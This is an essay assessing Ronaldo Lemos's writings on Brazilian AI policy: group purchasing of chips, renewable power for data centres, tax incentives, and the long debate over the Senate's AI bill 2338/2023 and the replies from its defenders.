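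In his 2024 columns, Lemos proposed remedies for the chip monopoly and a role for Brazil in supplying AI with electricity. When he wrote about lawmaking, he criticised the Senate and hardly mentioned the companies. It is unclear what he thinks of OpenAI's power, or of the Chinese models that anyone can download and Brazil could run on its own machines. After the columns discussed here were published, Folha's owner signed a content deal with OpenAI (2026) in May 2026, so anything he writes about OpenAI in Folha now will appear in a paper that does business with it.

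### Buying chips together

Lemos proposed that countries respond to the chip monopoly by buying as a group, in a column published in English as ITS Rio's *Against the Risk of Monopoly, a Global Partnership* (7 August 2024). His model was a proposal from 34 researchers who met in Bellagio, Italy, in 1999, when many countries couldn't afford vaccines. They suggested that countries pool their purchases to get lower prices, larger quantities and faster delivery. This led to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which Lemos credited with vaccinating half of the world's children.

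Pooling works because it turns many small, uncertain orders into one large, predictable order. A vaccine maker that can count on selling millions of doses for years can build a factory and accept a thin margin. Several manufacturers can also compete for the order.

Chips are a harder case. Nvidia dominated the market for AI chips in 2024, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, made nearly all of the most advanced ones. Nvidia could sell every chip TSMC could make for it, mostly to American cloud companies with far larger budgets than a group of middle-income countries would have, so it had little reason to offer such a group a discount. A buyers' club might still have got its members chips sooner, but it couldn't have protected them from American export controls.

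### Electricity and dependence

Lemos was more ambitious for Brazil's electricity. In *Brazil’s Path to Wealth Through Renewable Energy for AI*, Lemos (2024) argued that AI depends on chips and electricity, and that Brazil could become the "Nvidia of renewable electricity". ITS Rio dates the English version 3 December 2024, but he mentions a Senate vote on hydrogen "last Wednesday", which suggests he wrote it around July.

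He noted that 93.1% of Brazil's electricity came from renewable sources in 2023, while Google's emissions had risen 48% in five years despite its promise to reach zero by 2030. Brazil could therefore attract data centres with clean power, or use the power to make hydrogen for export.

I find the data centres much more plausible than the hydrogen. Making hydrogen, shipping it and turning it back into electricity wastes roughly two thirds of the energy, whereas sending data abroad by cable costs very little. The comparison with Nvidia is too generous. Nvidia earns so much because its rivals struggle to match its chips, but many countries can sell clean electricity.

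One of Lemos's figures can't be right. He wrote that Nvidia shipped 100,000 chips in 2023 and that they consumed 7.3 terawatt-hours. That is about 8,300 watts per chip, running all year, but Nvidia's best chip at the time drew about 700. A server with eight chips would fit the higher number. The total energy use may still be about right, so the mistake doesn't damage his argument.

Lemos returned to the subject in a presentation to the Senate, *Regulação de Data Centers de IA no Brasil*. He warned that Brazil could become a passive recipient of infrastructure that other countries design, and lose its technological and energy sovereignty. The slides are undated but mention a deal from March 2026.

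His plan would steer new data centres away from the Southeast and Centre-West, which by his figures hold 85% of the industry, and towards the Northeast, where ten transatlantic cables already land in Fortaleza. According to the slides, a megawatt-hour used in the surrounding state of Ceará produces about 40% less carbon dioxide than one used in São Paulo and takes half the water. For hours without enough wind or sun, he proposed biomethane, which producers can make from sugar-cane waste.

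This would bring investment to the Northeast, but it would do less for sovereignty. If an American company owns a data centre in Fortaleza, it decides who may use the machines, and American courts can order it to hand over data it stores there. Brazil could tax or regulate the building, which would give it some leverage but not control over the models.

Redata, a tax scheme that Lemos wanted to revive, went slightly further. Companies that took the tax break had to keep 10% of their capacity for the domestic market and put 2% into research and development. The government created Redata in September 2025 through a provisional measure, which takes effect immediately but lapses unless Congress approves it in time. The measure lapsed on 25 February 2026. The Chamber of Deputies had passed a replacement the day before, but the Senate had not voted on it.

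### April 2024: what does Brazil want?

Lemos had published two columns against the Senate's approach to regulating AI before he wrote about chips. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, had introduced Bill 2338/2023, which a commission of jurists drafted. In the spring of 2024, the Senate announced that it would vote on the bill by the end of April.

In his column of 9 April, Lemos said the plan surprised him because there was so little agreement on solutions. He complained that the bill followed the European Union's AI Act, although rules that suit Europe may not suit Brazil, and that its drafters had barely listened to industry, scientists or civil society. Lemos, himself a lawyer, wrote that lawyers had predominated in the final texts.

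He added that the AI Act would not fully apply until 2026, so Brazil would be adopting a law whose effects nobody knew, even in Europe. He therefore wanted Brazilians to decide what they wanted from AI before writing the rules.

Lack of agreement is a weak reason to wait, since legislatures mostly vote on things people disagree about. Lemos needed to show that a longer debate would produce better solutions, and his best evidence was that it had done so in Brazil before, with the Marco Civil.

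His point about the untested law has held up better. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, so Brazil could have ended up with duties that the Commission wanted to delay. But while Brazil waits, someone denied a loan by a faulty program can ask for a review under the country's data protection law and has little else to rely on. The electoral court's deepfake rules, which Lemos thought had given Brazil more time, don't help in such cases.

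The complaint about Europe is incomplete. A biased hiring program harms a Brazilian much as it harms a Spaniard, and the same rule might help both. The stronger objection is that Europe has richer regulators and a larger market, so companies have more reason to comply there instead of leaving. Lemos came closest to this objection when he quoted the TCU, the court that audits Brazil's federal government. It warned that companies might spend time and money on complex rules instead of investing in technology.

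### May 2024: India's example

Five weeks later, in *Brazil Can Shine Bright with Artificial Intelligence at the G20* (2024), Lemos offered India as an example. India had used its presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies, to promote digital public infrastructure, meaning shared digital systems that a country provides as a public service. Brazil held the presidency in 2024 and planned to show the world an AI law instead. Lemos doubted that a law so close to Europe's would impress anyone.

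Pix, one of his examples, shows the appeal of such infrastructure. Brazil's central bank runs the payment system and writes its rules. Banks and payment apps connect to it, and the largest must take part. A customer of any of them can pay a customer of any other within seconds. None of the companies owns the network, so they have to compete on their services. A government that builds something like this limits private power without policing every company's conduct.

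Lemos supported his criticism of the bill with figures from the Digital Innovation Movement. The group found that about a third of the bill's provisions referred to the European framework, and that 95% of the text created obligations or bureaucratic structures while only 5% dealt with competitiveness.

Lemos didn't mention that the Digital Innovation Movement is an association of digital companies, which have an interest in lighter rules. The count is also hard to interpret, because one generous exemption can matter more to a company than ten minor duties. Later in the column Lemos described the 95% as "risk aspects", although a clause that creates a bureaucratic structure, such as a supervisory council, may have nothing to do with risk.

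He also wrote that European law, unlike the Brazilian bill, included measures to secure jobs and competitiveness. He is partly right about competitiveness, since the AI Act gives small companies easier access to supervised testing, but the Act does very little to secure jobs.

Lemos wanted to replace the bill with a broad three-month public consultation, followed by an original law that also covered employment, competitiveness and education. He didn't say what the law should require on any of these subjects, or which of the European duties he would drop. He also didn't propose any public infrastructure for AI, such as shared computing power or collections of Portuguese text, though he had praised India for what it had built.

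The timetable was optimistic too. He hoped Brazil could present the law at the G20, whose leaders met in Rio de Janeiro in mid-November. Three months of consultation would have left about three months to draft a new text and get it through both houses of Congress.

### Whom the Senate heard

The more concrete complaint was about the time allowed for consultation. The bill's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, published a new version on 24 April 2024 and gave the public until 8 May to comment. Lemos said 66% of the material was new. *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), from his institute, ITS Rio, covered only a few points because the deadline left so little time. It asked for "ampla, geral e irrestrita" (broad, general and unrestricted) participation, a phrase Brazilians know as the slogan of the amnesty campaign under the military dictatorship.

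Gomes disagreed. According to a Senado Federal transcript, he told a hearing that the debate had already gone through hundreds of public hearings. He and Lemos may both have had a point, because they meant different things by consultation. At a Senate hearing, invited speakers get about ten minutes each, whereas for the Marco Civil the government put the draft online and let anyone comment on individual articles.

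Lemos also admired Taiwan, which he said was gathering opinions on AI from its entire population. A later column, *Audrey Tang, a Leading Figure in Digital Democracy, Visits Brazil* (Lemos, 2024), presented Taiwan's former digital minister as proof that the internet could offer something better than fake news and polarisation.

Taiwan has used a tool called Polis, where people write short statements and vote on other people's. Nobody can reply to a statement, which removes most of the incentive to quarrel. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements win support across the groups. A legislature could use it to find where opponents already agree, although it counts only the people who choose to take part, who are always a small share of the population.

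Lemos didn't discuss how consultation affects companies' influence. A two-week deadline suits companies with full-time legal departments better than volunteer groups, so his three months might have reduced the companies' advantage. But companies can also use a long consultation to send more objections, and an open website doesn't stop them from meeting senators privately.

Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) lists Lemos as a speaker by video at a 4 September Senate hearing on self-regulation and good practices, along with a lawyer from the National Confederation of Industry.

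### The reply from the bill's defenders

The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, eight months after Lemos's April column. The bill takes a risk-based approach, in which the rules depend mainly on how people use a system and grow stricter as the potential harm increases. Brasil de Fato (2024) gave the example of facial recognition, which could count as low-risk when it unlocks a phone and as high-risk when the police use it for mass surveillance in public places.

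Deciding which uses of AI are dangerous is partly political. Kalil's *Antropologia da regulação algorítmica* therefore treats risk, rights and governance as categories to examine within the disputes over the bill.

In July 2025 Folha published *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, in which Bruno Bioni, Laura Schertel Mendes and Virgílio Almeida defended the Senate's text. Bioni directs the organisation Data Privacy Brasil, and Almeida was once responsible for information technology policy at the science ministry. Mendes had been rapporteur of the commission of jurists, so she was defending a bill she had helped to write. The three answered critics of the bill in general and did not name Lemos.

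They denied that the bill was a copy of the AI Act. They wrote that the Senate had gone through four substitute texts and ended up with one less prescriptive than Europe's 200 pages. Existing agencies would supervise AI in their own sectors and the data protection authority would coordinate them, whereas Europe had created a central AI office. To illustrate the risk-based approach, they wrote that a program for irrigating fields would need no impact assessment, but one that decides who gets social assistance would face much stricter requirements.

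This doesn't quite refute Lemos, because he was criticising the text of spring 2024 and they were defending the one that passed in December, which may be more Brazilian. But the later text keeps the European idea of sorting uses by risk. They also draw too sharp a contrast between a Europe that regulates in advance and a Brazil that regulates afterwards, since an impact assessment is most useful before anyone relies on the system.

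They disagree more clearly about the process. Lemos thought the Senate had skipped the question of what Brazil wants. Bioni and colleagues thought a year and a half of debate had largely answered it, and they asked the Chamber to improve the existing bill. By then, some of the civil society groups that Lemos wanted to include sided with Bioni and colleagues. Paula Guedes of the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede told Brasil de Fato that the bill was urgent because companies were already using AI and digital artists were losing work.

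The three are more direct than Lemos about company power. They recalled that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the US Congress in 2023 for an agency to license AI models. Two years later, the industry was telling Congress something very different, which they attributed partly to the industry's new closeness to the Trump administration. They also wanted Cade, Brazil's competition authority, to do more against monopolies. Cade can investigate a company that abuses its position, which a buyers' club for chips cannot do.

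Lemos's remaining disagreement with Bioni and colleagues is smaller than the argument about Europe suggests. They asked for money for digital literacy, support for open AI systems and regular reviews of the national AI plan. These proposals cover some of what Lemos wanted on education and competitiveness. Their list of improvements has nothing specific on jobs, so his complaint about employment still applies.

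Both sides also cite Pix. Bioni and colleagues say it proves that innovation can grow under strict regulation. It does, but the central bank built Pix as well as regulating it, whereas Bill 2338 mainly sets up supervision. Pix therefore supports Lemos's praise for public infrastructure better than it supports the bill.

The "Texas" in Bioni and colleagues' title refers to a state law in Goiás that, in their view, put the rights of AI developers first and used simpler environmental rules to attract data centres. In his 2026 slides, Lemos called the Northeast the "Texas of the Southern Hemisphere", referring to its wind and sun. He asked for faster environmental approval in special zones there, which Bioni and colleagues would probably object to. But he also wanted binding limits on energy and water use, and a compulsory check for water shortages before a very large data centre is licensed.

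### The bill in the Chamber

Bill 2338 has been in the Chamber of Deputies since the Senate passed it. In September 2025, Bioni's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, sent its proposals to the Chamber's special committee on AI in *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025). Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that on 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still working on the text and that he wanted an agreement with the Senate before the vote. He wanted one because any changes the Chamber makes go back to the Senate, which can reject them.

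By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) pointed out that companies had no general AI law to follow but already faced severe rules from the electoral court. Lemos had recommended roughly this sequence in 2024, though he probably did not intend a delay of more than two years.

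On 1 October 2026 the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). When a new Chamber takes office in February 2027, its rules will shelve many unfinished bills but not those from the Senate, so Bill 2338 should survive even without a vote.

It is unclear what Lemos wrote about the bill in Folha in 2025 and 2026. In the 2026 slides, he asked senators to approve the AI framework as part of a package with the data-centre bill, a renewed Redata and support for biomethane. He also wanted to move the algorithmic transparency rules from the data-centre bill to the AI framework, so by then he accepted that Brazil needed a general AI law that imposed duties.

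He also wrote with more urgency than in April 2024, and said Brazil had 18 to 36 months to settle its place in the global AI race. He did not say whether the Senate's text resolved his 2024 objections or whether he still wanted the three-month consultation.
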